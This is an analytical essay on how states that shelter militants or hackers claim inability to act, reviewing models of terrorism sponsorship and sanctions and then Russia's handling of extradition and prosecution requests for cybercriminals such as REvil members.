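Sanctions drain the host state's resources. A sponsor then has less to give the group, so the group's chance falls from $bp$ to $(b-1)p$, but a mere host has less to spend on police and border guards, so the chance rises from $p/b$ to $p/(b-1)$.

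### A worked example

Bapat and colleagues illustrate the model with $p = 0.3$, $\varphi = 0.18$, $k = 0.35$ and $c_T = 0.25$. They chose these numbers to draw a graph and did not estimate them from any real conflict. For a host state with a mid-range capacity of 1.4, the group has the following chances of success.

| | Sponsor | Mere host |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Sanctions | 0.12 | 0.75 |

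A sponsor that backs an attack and avoids sanctions gains 0.42 and loses 0.35, for a net gain of 0.07. If the outside government recognizes that the sponsor's claim of weakness is false and imposes sanctions, the sponsor gains only 0.12, loses the same 0.35 and loses another 0.18 in trade, which leaves it 0.41 worse off.

The outside government would also pay heavily for a mistake. Sanctions on a sponsor cut the group's chance of success by 0.30, but sanctions on a mere host raise it by about 0.54. In both cases the outside government gives up trade worth 0.25. Sanctions pay only if its estimate that it faces a sponsor is above

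$$\Omega^* = \frac{p + (b-1)b^2\varphi}{p(1-b+b^2)} = \frac{0.441}{0.468} \approx 0.94$$

A state considering sanctions must be about 94% sure that its target is a sponsor and not merely a host. Even if sanctions cost it nothing, it would have to be 64% sure, because sanctioning a host does more harm than sanctioning a sponsor does good. The two independent signs in the earlier example, which brought the odds to 16 to 1, fall just short of the higher threshold. A small remaining doubt is therefore enough to protect a sponsor, even if it convinces no one that it is innocent.

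### Weak, middling and strong states

The model's results fall into three ranges of capacity. With the paper's values, the boundaries are at 1.17 ($k/p$) and 1.67 ($p/\varphi$).

A state with a capacity below 1.17 is too weak for sponsorship to be worthwhile. At a capacity of 1.1, its help would raise the group's chance of success to 0.33 but cost 0.35. The outside government can work this out, so it attributes any attack to a group acting on its own and does not impose sanctions. Bapat and colleagues think this fits the Democratic Republic of the Congo under Joseph Kabila. Hutu militias hostile to Rwanda operated there, but the government controlled so little of its territory that it was more likely unable to disarm them than secretly running them.

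A state with a capacity above 1.67 also escapes sanctions, but for a different reason. If a state this strong opposed the group, the group's chance of success would fall below 0.18. That is less than the 0.25 cost of fighting, so an independent group would not attack from there. The outside government can therefore infer from an attack that the state is a sponsor. It still doesn't impose sanctions, because sanctions on a sponsor never improve its position by more than 0.30, and the trade it would lose is now worth more than that. At a capacity of 1.8, for example, the trade is worth 0.32. A strong sponsor gains nothing by claiming weakness, because in the model it would escape sanctions even if it confessed.

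In the paper's example, the United States suspected in the 1990s that al-Qaeda was getting money from Saudi charities, and Saudi Arabia denied any connection. Sanctions might have raised petrol prices in America, or led the Saudis to buy less American government debt, which would have pushed up interest rates. On this account, Washington held back from sanctions because it feared the economic damage, whether or not it believed the Saudi denials.

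Pretending to be weak is useful between these two boundaries. The state is strong enough to gain from sponsoring attacks but not so strong that any attack must have been its doing, and sanctions are easy enough to impose that the threat is credible. The outside government's best response is to be unpredictable. If it never punished attacks, every sponsor would order them, but if it punished every attack, sponsors would stop and the sanctions would fall only on states that merely host the attackers. If the government is initially 95% sure that it faces a sponsor and the state's capacity is 1.4, it imposes sanctions after about 15% of attacks, just enough to cancel the sponsor's expected gain. The sponsor backs an attack about 86% of the time.

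If the outside government initially sees only a 45% chance that the state is a sponsor, it would prefer not to impose sanctions. But without sanctions, a group in a mere host has little to gain from attacking, because its 0.21 chance of success is worth less than the 0.25 cost of an attack. In the model, such a group attacks only about 5% of the time. An attack therefore raises the outside government's estimate that the state is a sponsor from 45% to 94%, and the government responds with sanctions about 7% of the time.

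That jump depends on groups weighing costs and benefits far more coolly than most of them probably do. A group may attack to attract recruits or avenge a dead leader, so an outside government that treated every attack as near-proof of state support would make serious mistakes. In the model, groups in a mere host also have a reason to seek sanctions, because sanctions raise their chance of success to 0.75. A state may therefore be telling the truth when it says terrorists are trying to provoke a quarrel between it and its neighbour.

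Bapat and colleagues conclude that the most effective sponsors are those nobody can definitively identify as sponsors. A state that openly backs a group invites sanctions, while one that passes for a mere host can use the proceeds of trade and aid to strengthen the group.

### Pakistan from 2001 to 2008

Pakistan is the paper's main example of a state in the middle range. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States offered it close economic and military ties if it cooperated, and threatened it with isolation and military power if it did not. President Musharraf agreed. American forces used bases in Pakistan against the Taliban in Afghanistan, and the Pakistani army also attacked Taliban strongholds. But in 2004 the Taliban regrouped and began attacking from Pakistan's tribal areas.

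One explanation was that Musharraf's government was under great strain and needed more help. Thousands of Pakistani soldiers died fighting the Taliban, and militants tried several times to assassinate Musharraf. A government that was only pretending to struggle would be unlikely to accept losses on that scale.

The other explanation was that Pakistan was using part of the American money to support the Taliban because it wanted Afghanistan to stay weak. Bapat and colleagues cite reports, some based on WikiLeaks documents, that Pakistani officials often warned al-Qaeda of American drone strikes. According to other intelligence reports, the ISI smuggled fighters across the Afghan border, sheltered them, and chose not to arrest members of al-Qaeda and of the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group. In 2011 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, and Admiral Michael Mullen said publicly that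 Pakistani support was making the Haqqani network more effective.

The paper is not entirely consistent about this evidence. Its opening pages describe a state that could control where al-Qaeda operated, but a later passage says outsiders may never know whether Pakistan was a sponsor or a mere host. The later passage is more defensible, because leaked reports of this kind can be wrong and the army's losses were real. Both explanations may be partly true if the state was divided, as Byman's work on the ISI suggests it may have been, but the model does not allow for a divided state.

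India had to make a similar judgement twice. In December 2001 militants attacked its parliament in New Delhi. Many Indian politicians assumed Pakistan was responsible, because it had long supported militants in Kashmir and Musharraf had ties to the ISI. But Musharraf must have known that India would blame him, so it would have been odd for him to order the attack. Pakistan said the militants had acted alone and wanted to make relations worse. Musharraf promised a crackdown and made many arrests. Prime Minister Vajpayee appeared to accept the explanation, and tensions eased over the next year.

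In late November 2008, members of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked targets in Mumbai, including two hotels. Pakistan again denied involvement and blamed "nonstate actors". This time India did not accept the explanation. After an investigation, it accused Pakistan of some complicity and suspended the "composite dialogue", their talks about territory and trade. Trade and investment between the two countries fell steeply in the next year.

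Pakistan gave much the same explanation after both attacks, but India's response changed. If the explanation was false in 2001, India's patience gave the sponsor seven more years, and if it was true in 2008, India's reaction weakened a government that was trying to control the group. Bapat and colleagues treat the attacks as separate examples of what happens when an outside government begins with a strong or a weak suspicion. A simpler reading is that India remembered the earlier promise to rein in the militants and trusted the second denial less, but a single-round model cannot represent this.

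### The test on American sanctions

The model predicts that states of middling capacity will face sanctions most often. Direct evidence is scarce, because governments rarely impose sanctions for harbouring terrorists. Between 1945 and 2005 they threatened such sanctions in only 25 cases and imposed them in 15. Four of the 15 produced the desired result, and all four also involved the threat or use of military force.

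Bapat and colleagues therefore counted American sanctions of every kind. They looked at countries where terrorists had attacked American interests between 1970 and 2005, leaving out NATO allies, the Group of Eight and other major powers. Their sample covered 85 countries and 3,725 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), in which the United States imposed sanctions 164 times. They measured capacity by income per head, by its logarithm, and by two indexes of how far a state reaches into its citizens' lives, based on measures including education and social security taxes.

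On all four measures, the likelihood of sanctions rose with capacity and then fell, as predicted, and the result was statistically significant each time. The number of attacks on American interests had no significant effect. The authors take this to mean that the American response depended on the other state's strength rather than on how much harm the United States had suffered. They acknowledge that the estimates for the most capable states are imprecise in the version with logged income, and they count three of the four versions as robust.

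The curve fits the model, but it would also fit several other explanations, because most of the sanctions may have had nothing to do with terrorism. The paper's defence is that governments often cite one complaint when they are punishing another. In the mid-1990s, for instance, the United States penalised Syria over drug trafficking, although few people thought Syria was important in the drug trade. Yet the results also show that a country that had just gone from democracy to dictatorship had four to five times the usual odds of facing sanctions, which suggests that many of the 164 sanctions were responses to coups. That would explain why the number of terrorist attacks made no difference.

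The sample also fits the theory poorly. It records where attacks took place, while the model is about the state from which the attackers operate. It leaves out the major powers, including Russia, so the evidence for the falling part of the curve comes from smaller rich countries. The peak is also hard to locate because the published figures are rounded. In the simplest version, they put it between about $6,000 and $18,000 of income per head, in 2005 dollars. Pakistan, the leading example of a middling state, was far poorer than that. The indexes of state reach may classify it differently, but income per head would put it among the weak states that, according to the model, outside governments leave alone.

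### Whether sanctions work as the model assumes

The model's high threshold depends on sanctions having very large effects. At a capacity of 1.4, sanctions on a mere host raise the group's chance of success to 0.75, even though that chance would be only 0.30 if the state did not resist the group at all. Economic hardship can turn people against a government, so some rise above 0.30 is possible, but a rise to 0.75 is very large. For weaker states the formula gives impossible results, such as a probability of 1.5 at a capacity of 1.2.

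The threshold stays high even if sanctions have a weaker effect on mere hosts. If they only stopped a mere host from resisting, so that the group's chance rose to 0.30, the threshold would fall from 94% to 88%, because the lost trade would still offset most of the outside government's possible gain. Assuming a weaker effect on sponsors changes the result more. If sanctions only ended a sponsor's help, they would reduce the group's chance from 0.42 to 0.30. That gain of 0.12 is less than the 0.25 lost in trade, so at these values the outside government would never impose sanctions and a sponsor would not need to pretend to be weak.

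The same four political scientists ran the closest later test of these assumptions. In *Economic Sanctions and the Dynamics of Terrorist Campaigns*, McLean, Hinkkainen and colleagues (2018) studied 209 campaigns between 1922 and 2006 by groups that operated across borders. They tested separately whether sanctions on countries where a group carried out attacks and sanctions on countries where it had its home base made police or soldiers more likely to destroy the group.

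Groups survived longer when the country they were attacking faced a blockade, other very costly sanctions, or restrictions on its imports. In 1977, for example, President Carter suspended military aid to Nicaragua and restricted exports of police equipment because of the government's human rights abuses. The sanctions weakened the Somoza regime against the Sandinista rebels, who overthrew it two years later. Sanctions on a group's home base mostly showed the opposite pattern. Embargoes and other costly sanctions there roughly tripled the rate at which groups collapsed, and restrictions on the country's exports had a similar effect. Blockades of home bases, however, unexpectedly almost eliminated the chance of collapse.

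These results support the general idea that sanctions can work in opposite directions, but they rest on very few events. Only 35 of the 209 campaigns ended because of police or military action. The estimated effect of a blockade is so extreme that probably no group in the data collapsed under one, which could easily be chance with so few collapses.

The results also do not quite test the 2016 model's most important assumption, which concerns the harm done by sanctioning a mere host, because McLean and colleagues count both sponsors and mere hosts as home bases. If sanctions on home bases generally shorten campaigns, sanctions on a mere host may do less harm than the model assumes, and outside governments could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

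Sanctions may also give a sponsor a reason to drop a group, though according to the earlier paper they could not do this alone. McLean and colleagues point to the Abu Nidal Organization, a terrorist group that Iraq expelled in 1983, Syria in 1987 and Libya in 1999, each time to get relief from international sanctions. *The Blame Game*, however, argues that American sanctions make terrorism more likely both inside the target country and against Americans. Where the media are free, people tend to blame their own government for the hardship, so it is mainly domestic terrorism that rises. If so, sanctions carry a risk even when the outside government has correctly identified a sponsor.

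### Hidden capacity, repeated attacks and other responses

The 2016 model assumes that everyone can see how capable the host state is and that only its intentions are hidden. But a state that says "we cannot" is often making a claim about its capacity, which can be hard to see. Bapat and colleagues believe that Saudi Arabia, a rich kingdom with an extensive intelligence network, must have known what its charities were doing. Byman's account of the kingdom's weak financial oversight suggests it may not have. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a state may be strong in one respect and weak in another, which a single number between 1 and 2 cannot represent.

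If outsiders could not observe capacity, sponsors would have even more reason to pretend. A sponsor with a capacity of 1.4 that passed for a state of 1.1 would escape suspicion altogether. It would also have a motive for chosen incapacity, since a visible asset such as a specialist police unit would make its excuses less believable. The model covers neither possibility, though both follow from its logic. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) identifies a different motive for pretending to be weak. In his model of a crisis between two states, a strong state may hide its strength while bargaining so that it can surprise its opponent if war breaks out.

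A sponsor that relies on doubt also has to worry about evidence accumulating over several attacks. Koster, Lindner and colleagues (2010), in *Terrorist Targeting, Information, and Secret Coalitions*, had already modelled this. They assume that a group with a state behind it can attack more often or more destructively than it could alone, so a long run of strong attacks gradually exposes the sponsor. The odds that the state is involved grow as

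$$\mu(t) = c\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where $c$ is the odds at the start, $t$ is time and $\lambda$ (lambda) is larger the more the attacks exceed what the group could do unaided. In one of their examples the odds start at 0.4, a probability of 29%, and $\lambda$ is 0.08. Punishing a real sponsor is worth 50 to the victim, while punishing a state without good evidence costs it 100 in political support. Retaliation is worth the risk once the odds reach 2, or 67%, which takes about 20 periods.

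The sponsor can delay that moment by keeping the attacks closer to what the group could do unaided, but they will then do less damage. A victim that is suffering badly may also strike before the evidence is good enough. Koster and colleagues suggest that Colombia did this on 1 March 2008, when it attacked a base of the FARC guerrillas inside Ecuador. The raiders captured computers containing evidence of Ecuadorian support for the guerrillas, which reduced the political damage from the raid.

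They also propose that the victim announce in advance that it will retaliate immediately. A sponsor cannot make a matching threat because it denies any connection to the group, so its best response is never to begin supporting it. This works in theory, but the group would continue to attack at its lower, unaided level, and the victim would have to recognise from the attacks alone that the state was no longer helping. A state that has ended its support can also resume it in secret. Schultz (2010) shows in *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* that this possibility can produce conflict even when both sides would prefer a settlement.

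Sponsors also differ in how much control they have. In the 2016 model, the sponsor alone decides whether the group attacks, but Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl distinguish sponsors that directly control a rebel group from those that support it from a distance. The United States, for example, backed the Contras in Nicaragua mainly with money. Bapat's earlier article, *Understanding State Sponsorship of Militant Groups* (2011), adds that a sponsor can make a group so powerful that it loses control of it. A state may therefore be telling the truth when it says it cannot stop a group, even though its own support caused the problem.

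Sanctions are the outside government's only tool in the 2016 model, though real governments can also offer help, make specific requests or use force. Bapat (2011) argues in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* that aid which stops when the terrorism stops gives a state little reason to end it. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War*, a 2024 model of states that may be unwilling or unable to make their own people obey an agreement, includes both payment and force. If the host state is militarily weak, the foreign state may have to pay for enforcement or tolerate violations to keep the peace. When that becomes too burdensome, the foreign state may prefer war, so a claim of weakness that protects a state from sanctions could expose it to attack.

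## How Russia has answered requests for ransomware suspects

When other governments ask Russia to hand over a suspect or help find one, its officials usually give a legal or diplomatic reason for refusing. They rarely say that Russia is too weak to stop the hackers on its territory, but a legal or diplomatic reason can protect a government in much the same way, because it presents the refusal as outside the government's control.

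Four reasons come up repeatedly, and each can be tested in a different way.

| Reason | Where it came up | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia does not extradite its citizens | Any request for a Russian who is in Russia | Whether Russia prosecutes the suspect itself |
| No treaty requires Russia to help | Estonia's request in 2007 | Whether Russia helps voluntarily, or has done so before |
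| There is not enough evidence | The case against the ransomware gang REvil in 2022 | What Russia asked for, and what it did with the evidence it had |
| The other side does not reciprocate | President Putin's offer in 2021, and official statements since 2022 | Whether Russia acts while the other side is cooperating |

The ban on extraditing citizens and the lack of a treaty are legal bars. A shortage of evidence is closer to incapacity, since investigators may be unable to prove a case without the victims' records, although the other government can solve this by sending them. A government that offers to hand over suspects if the other side does the same is implying that it could hand them over now, so an offer of reciprocity is not a claim of inability.

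### The ban on extraditing citizens

Article 61 of Russia's 1993 constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. The ban predates the rise of ransomware, and many countries have similar ones. Germany's constitution allows Germans to be extradited only to other members of the European Union or to an international court, and Brazil's forbids extraditing any native-born citizen.

A refusal to extradite based on Article 61 does not show whether the Russian government is sheltering hackers, because a government that wanted to punish them would have to give the same answer.

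States that protect their citizens from extradition are normally expected to try them at home. Under the European Convention on Extradition of 1957, a state that refuses to hand over a citizen must, if asked, submit the case to its own prosecutors. The United States likewise expected Russia to pursue the REvil suspects "within its own system", as an official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) after a reporter pointed out that there was no extradition treaty with Russia.

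A more useful test is whether Russia prosecutes the suspects it will not extradite. Article 61 of its constitution bans the extradition of Russian citizens, but it does not stop Russian police from questioning a suspect, searching his home or seizing his servers. In 2021 the FBI was looking for Yevgeniy Polyanin, a 28-year-old Russian accused of carrying out REvil attacks, and the *Daily Mail* traced him to a $380,000 house in Siberia. Russian police had apparently made no effort to arrest him, and the ban on extradition does not explain why.

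### Vladimir Levin and the years of cooperation

Russia used to give much more help under the same constitution. In 1994 Vladimir Levin, a system administrator in St Petersburg, broke into the system that Citibank's corporate customers used to wire money. He and his accomplices made about 40 transfers totaling nearly $11 million. Russia and the United States had recently signed an agreement on police cooperation, but they had no extradition treaty, and Article 61 protected Levin from extradition as long as he stayed in Russia.

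Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals* reports that Russian police then seized computers used in the thefts and let FBI agents copy one of them. Steven Garfinkel, a former agent who worked on the case, calls the evidence they found "kind of the key to the whole case". In March 1995 British police arrested Levin at the airport in London while he was on his way to a computer fair in Rotterdam. Britain extradited him to New York, where he pleaded guilty and received a three-year sentence. Garfinkel says the Russian police had told the FBI about Levin's travel plans, whereas earlier accounts said that the FBI had lured him to London.

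If Garfinkel is right, the Russian police obeyed the ban and still helped bring Levin before an American judge. This is one retired agent's recollection, but other evidence suggests cooperation was fairly routine. By 1998 Russia had helped with some 660 American investigative leads. A treaty on mutual legal assistance, meaning formal help such as obtaining records or questioning witnesses, took effect in 2002. Between 2007 and 2009 the two countries exchanged about 800 requests a year, although the quality of the answers varied.

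The Russian police could help only up to a point. In the late 1990s the FBI was investigating Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins to American military and government networks. William Kinane, then an FBI attaché in Moscow, says interior ministry officers worked hard on the case and traced the break-ins to front groups for the FSB, Russia's main security service. His contact at the ministry then invited him over for a drink and told him apologetically, "We can't do anything more for you."

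The contact was probably sincere, since ordinary police could hardly arrest people working for the FSB. But another part of the Russian state was apparently running the break-ins and could have stopped them.

Helping foreign investigators later became dangerous for individual Russian officers. Sergei Mikhailov, an FSB official, had given an American investigator a copy of the database of CarderPlanet, a forum for trading stolen bank cards. In December 2016 Russia arrested him on suspicion of giving the FBI classified information in a different case, and a court later sentenced him to 22 years for treason. An officer who now learned of a suspect's holiday plans would have a strong reason not to pass them on.

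Zero Day's interviewees find it hard to say exactly when cooperation declined. They mention the Magnitsky Act, a US sanctions law of 2012, as well as Russia's grant of asylum to Edward Snowden, its annexation of Crimea and its interference in the 2016 US election. Luke Dembosky, a former Justice Department official, says the decline was not steady, and that the two countries worked together on security for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi despite the tension.

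Throughout these changes, the citizenship ban stayed in force and there was no extradition treaty. The new treaty on legal assistance slightly improved the legal position. The law therefore cannot explain why Russia helped more in some years than in others. Political relations and the interests of the security services are more likely explanations.

### Estonia's request in 2007

In late April 2007, after Estonia decided to move a Soviet war monument, cyberattacks paralysed Estonian government websites. Some of the attackers appeared to be in Russia. A delegation of Russian members of parliament visited Estonia in early May and promised all available help with the investigation. On 10 May Estonian prosecutors sent Moscow a formal request for help tracing the attackers. The Russian prosecutor general's office refused, and its reply reached Estonia on 28 June.

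Estonia had not asked for anyone's extradition, so Article 61 did not apply. Russia instead refused by arguing that the two countries' legal-assistance agreement did not cover what Estonia wanted. In The Baltic Times' *Cyber attacks lead to war of words*, the Estonian prosecutors say they regret that Russia chose to interpret the agreement differently, and call the refusal a clear "lack of willingness to cooperate".

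Lawyers can disagree in good faith about what a treaty covers, but a treaty of this kind sets out only the help that a state must give. Russia was free to give more, for example by suggesting a different form of request or opening its own investigation. The Levin case shows that Russian police had once gone well beyond their treaty obligations. The flat refusal is therefore better evidence of unwillingness than a refusal to extradite would have been, though the dispute over the monument may have made Moscow unwilling to do Estonia any favours, whoever the attackers were.

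Konstantin Goloskokov, a member of the pro-Kremlin youth group Nashi, later publicly claimed responsibility for the cyberattacks on Estonia. In The Moscow Times' *Nashi Activist Says He Led Estonia Cyberattacks*, he says he led several dozen "IT specialists" in the attacks, that they acted independently of Nashi, and that they broke no law. He may have been boasting, but the Russian authorities now had a named person to question and could no longer plead ignorance.

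### Rival requests for suspects arrested abroad

As Russian help became less reliable, American investigators increasingly waited for suspects to travel. Many Russian hackers took holidays in countries that would hand them over, such as Thailand and Cyprus. The Maldives had no extradition agreement with the United States, but in 2014 it handed over Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, in what Russia called a kidnapping.

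Russia later began to compete for such suspects with its own extradition requests. Czech police arrested Yevgeny Nikulin, accused of hacking LinkedIn, in October 2016. Spanish police arrested Pyotr Levashov in April 2017 on American charges of running a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. In July, Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, whom the United States accused of laundering billions of dollars through a cryptocurrency exchange. Russia requested the extradition of all three, citing in Nikulin's case a 2009 online theft of a few thousand dollars.

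The requests failed. The Czech Republic and Spain sent Nikulin and Levashov to the United States in 2018. Greece sent Vinnik to France in 2020. Prosecutors there linked him to the Locky ransomware, but the court convicted him only of money laundering. He reached the United States in 2022.

Russia's request for Nikulin may have been sincere. A prosecutor with an old complaint against a suspect might well act on it after learning that foreign police are holding him. But in that case Russia already had a reason to investigate Nikulin before he left the country. If the charge was a pretext, it was presumably meant to bring him home and keep him out of an American court, which would be close to sheltering him. To judge which is more likely, an outside government could check when Russia opened the case and whether investigators had worked on it before the foreign arrest.

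The men's treatment after they returned to Russia may also show whether Russian prosecutors wanted them for the crimes named in Russia's extradition requests. The United States deported Nikulin in 2023, and in February 2025 it released Vinnik in exchange for Marc Fogel, an American teacher imprisoned in Russia. Russian prosecutors could then have put both men on trial for those crimes.

### Putin's offer and the REvil arrests

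In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, one of the largest fuel pipelines in the United States, for several days. Another soon hit the meat processor JBS. In June, a few days before he met President Biden in Geneva, Putin told Russian state television that Russia would hand over cyber criminals if the United States agreed to do the same. The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Exchange Cyber Criminals With U.S., Putin Says* notes, however, that Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russians.

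Putin could not have lifted the ban on extraditing Russian citizens by signing a treaty. The ban is in Article 61 of the constitution, which belongs to a chapter that parliament cannot amend, so changing it would require a new constitution. At most, he was offering to exchange foreigners in Russia for suspects in the United States. He risked nothing by making the offer, so it is weak evidence that he wanted to cooperate.

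A more useful result of the Geneva meeting was a group of White House and Kremlin experts on ransomware. The Americans used the group to give Russia information about individuals in Russia who had attacked important US infrastructure, so Russia could no longer claim not to know who they were. Biden also pressed Putin in a call in July, and later told him that he expected Russia to act when it received information about specific people.

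On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of REvil, which had been one of the most damaging ransomware gangs in the world. In 2021 the gang had used the servers of Kaseya, a Florida software company, to spread ransomware to thousands of businesses. Krebs on Security (2022) lists what the FSB seized, including 426 million roubles, over $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars. The FSB said it had acted on a US appeal that identified the gang's leader. A US official said on a White House call that one of the arrested men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

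The raids show that Russia could act against suspects at home without an extradition treaty or a change to Article 61. Their timing suggests a link to the standoff over Ukraine. Russia then had about 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border, and the United States was threatening severe sanctions if they invaded. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy", a signal that cooperation would continue if Washington did not impose severe sanctions.

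This reading is plausible but hard to prove. About six months passed between Biden's call in July and the raids, and investigating a gang could reasonably take that long. The American official welcomed the arrests, said that Washington did not connect them with Ukraine, and declined to comment on the Kremlin's motives.

### The end of contact and the narrow charges

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, less than six weeks after the arrests, and the expert group stopped meeting. Russian officials blame Washington. In TASS's April 2022 article *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*, Oleg Khramov of the Russian Security Council says that Russia sent the White House proposals for protecting both countries' critical infrastructure, and that the White House responded by withdrawing from the talks and closing the channel. He repeated the accusation in December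 2025.

The American account differs mainly in emphasis. In CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports*, a spokesperson for the US National Security Council said that the group had not met "since Russia's brutal war on Ukraine". The spokesperson did not say that Russia had ended the talks, so Khramov is probably right about who withdrew, but he leaves out the evident reason, which was the invasion.

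Russian officials then said the break had damaged the REvil case. In April a deputy interior minister, Sergei Lebedev, complained that "foreign partners" were in no hurry to send the information needed to prosecute the suspects for other crimes. By late May, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, prosecutors could accuse the men only of using stolen card details from two Mexicans living in the United States to buy goods online. They had not found the victims or any record of the damage. The US Justice Department declined to comment when SC Magazine asked about the lack of cooperation.

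The complaint has some merit. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy expert in Moscow, told CyberScoop that investigators would naturally need evidence from foreign police or the victims because the gang had not attacked Russian organisations, though he said this might look like an excuse. A list of names is enough to start an investigation, but a court needs to know which computers were attacked, how much the victims lost and what links the attack to the accused.

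But Russia had the suspects and some of the evidence. In the Levin case, the decisive material came from computers in Russia. The legal-assistance treaty also remained in force. According to Interfax (2025), Khramov himself described it as current in December 2025 and proposed it as the basis for renewed cooperation. Russian prosecutors could therefore have used it to request the records of a particular attack, such as the one on Kaseya, without a meeting of the expert group. A copy of such a request, and of the American reply, would be better evidence than either side's public complaints.

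Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, set much the same standard for the Americans. In TASS's *US rejecting dialogue on cyber sphere with Russia undermines information security*, he says they should send any suspicions through official channels with "specific facts and evidence". That standard is fair, and it applies equally to Russia's claim that the United States failed to respond.

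Some of the suspects' lawyers tried to use the break in contact to get the case dropped. One suggested releasing the men so they could help the Russian security services against Ukrainian hackers. Another asked Khramov to intervene with the prosecutors, but his staff said he would not interfere. The men stayed in custody, although the break would have been a convenient moment to release them if the arrests had been only a show for Washington.

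### The sentences of 2024 and 2025

On 25 October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to terms of four and a half, five, five and a half and six years. It convicted all four of illegally circulating means of payment, and two of them also of using and distributing malicious software. *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces a translation of Kommersant's report on the verdict. Dissent, a blogger who had been in contact with people in the gang, was baffled by the verdict. Dissent regarded REvil as pro-Russian, knew of no political line it had crossed, and had expected Russia to drop the case once the Americans lost interest.

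On 23 June 2025, a Russian court convicted four more defendants of trafficking in stolen payment data and using malicious software. It sentenced each to five years but released them immediately because of the time they had already spent in detention. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that the court also confiscated two BMWs, 51.8 million roubles and $497,000 from one of the men, and a Mercedes from another.

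Their release was less lenient than it looks. They had been in custody for a little over 41 months, and Russian law generally counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony. On that basis they had served

$$41 \times 1.5 = 61.5 \text{ months}$$

of a 60-month sentence. The court may have chosen the sentence with this in mind, but three and a half years in a Russian jail is still a substantial punishment.

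The charges are the weaker part of Russia's record. By the time of the verdicts, the case included malicious software and, in the 2025 trial, mainly American victims, so investigators had apparently looked beyond the two Mexican cardholders without American help. But the 2025 case did not concern REvil's large ransomware attacks, and the charges reported in 2024 did not mention them. Nobody was convicted over Colonial Pipeline, although the Americans believed the man responsible was among those arrested. Only eight of the 14 detainees were brought to court. One of Dissent's contacts in the gang said the FSB had questioned him for about two hours and let him go.

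Russia seems to have acted against REvil for reasons of its own, and then let its courts finish the case on the charges that were easiest to prove. It kept eight members locked up for years after the diplomatic benefit had gone, which it would not have done if it were simply sheltering the group. But it would probably have tried harder to charge them with ransomware if it had been determined to punish that crime.

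The verdicts alone cannot show whether Russia avoided the ransomware charges or lacked the evidence for them. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, thinks Russia had little interest in suppressing ransomware because attacks on foreigners annoy Western governments and keep the gangs from attacking Russians. Both his explanation and Shakirov's would account for the narrow charges.

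### What other countries do with the same suspects

A state can extradite a suspect without a treaty, as Japan recently did. On 26 May 2026, Japanese police detained a 28-year-old Russian who was on holiday in Osaka. German investigators believe he was one of the main developers for Qilin, a group that rents out ransomware for a share of the proceeds. After Qilin attacked a logistics company in western Germany, the investigators got into the group's network and his computer, and so knew about his trip in advance. Japan's police have confirmed the extradition, but reports differ on its date. The Insider, citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that he was flown to Frankfurt on 2 October, while *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany* (Greig, 2026) cites a Japanese report that he was transferred in June.

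Germany and Japan have no extradition treaty, but Japanese law allows a suspect to be handed over after a court reviews the case. Japan also had a reason to keep the suspect, because Qilin had claimed an attack on the brewer Asahi that disrupted its business for weeks. However, he was a foreigner in Japan, and Japan too normally refuses to extradite its own citizens unless a treaty allows it. The case therefore undermines the lack of a treaty as a reason for Russia to refuse, but not its ban on extraditing citizens.

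Other governments have also extradited Russians. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) lists one extradition each from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand in about three months. Extradition can be slow even when the host state is willing. Searzhudin Aktulayev is accused of sending malicious files to about 80,000 users of a freelancing website. Cyprus arrested him in May 2025 and extradited him 15 months later. A long delay is therefore poor evidence of bad faith unless the host state has also done nothing in the meantime.

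Denis Obrezko, whom Thailand extradited, worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017, according to an FBI affidavit described by RFE/RL. He has pleaded not guilty to hacking American companies and government agencies. His case concerns alleged espionage, so Russia would have had a reason to protect him that may not apply to an ordinary ransomware suspect.

Governments willing to act against ransomware suspects also have other priorities. In June 2025, French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport because the United States accused him of negotiating ransoms for a ransomware gang, which he denied. The United States requested his extradition, but in January 2026 France let him return to Russia in exchange for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher imprisoned there.

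Russia's part in the exchange is also ambiguous. The exchange shows that Russia was willing to give something up for Kasatkin's return, as it had been for Vladislav Klyushin, a businessman convicted in the United States of trading on hacked information, who went home in a larger prisoner swap in 2024. But governments try to recover their citizens for many reasons, and Kasatkin had not been convicted of anything. Russia's handling of the American accusation after his return would be better evidence than the exchange.

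The Qilin investigation could be a clearer test. German authorities have identified three other leading members of the group and believe they are in Russia. If they are Russian citizens, Article 61 prevents Russia from sending them to Germany, but it does not prevent Russian police from questioning them, seizing their computers or charging them in a Russian court.

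## What Russia's arrests at home show about its capacity

German investigators cannot observe whether Russian police are unable to find the Qilin suspects or have decided not to look for them, but they can compare the case with how Russia deals with other cybercriminals. If a state acts quickly against one group, it could probably have acted against a similar group that it leaves alone.

The less similar the two groups are, the weaker this inference is. They should be about equally hard to find, arrest and convict. A business that keeps cash in its employees' flats, for example, is an easier target than a programmer working under a false name. The same agencies should be responsible for both groups, and the state should know about as much about each.

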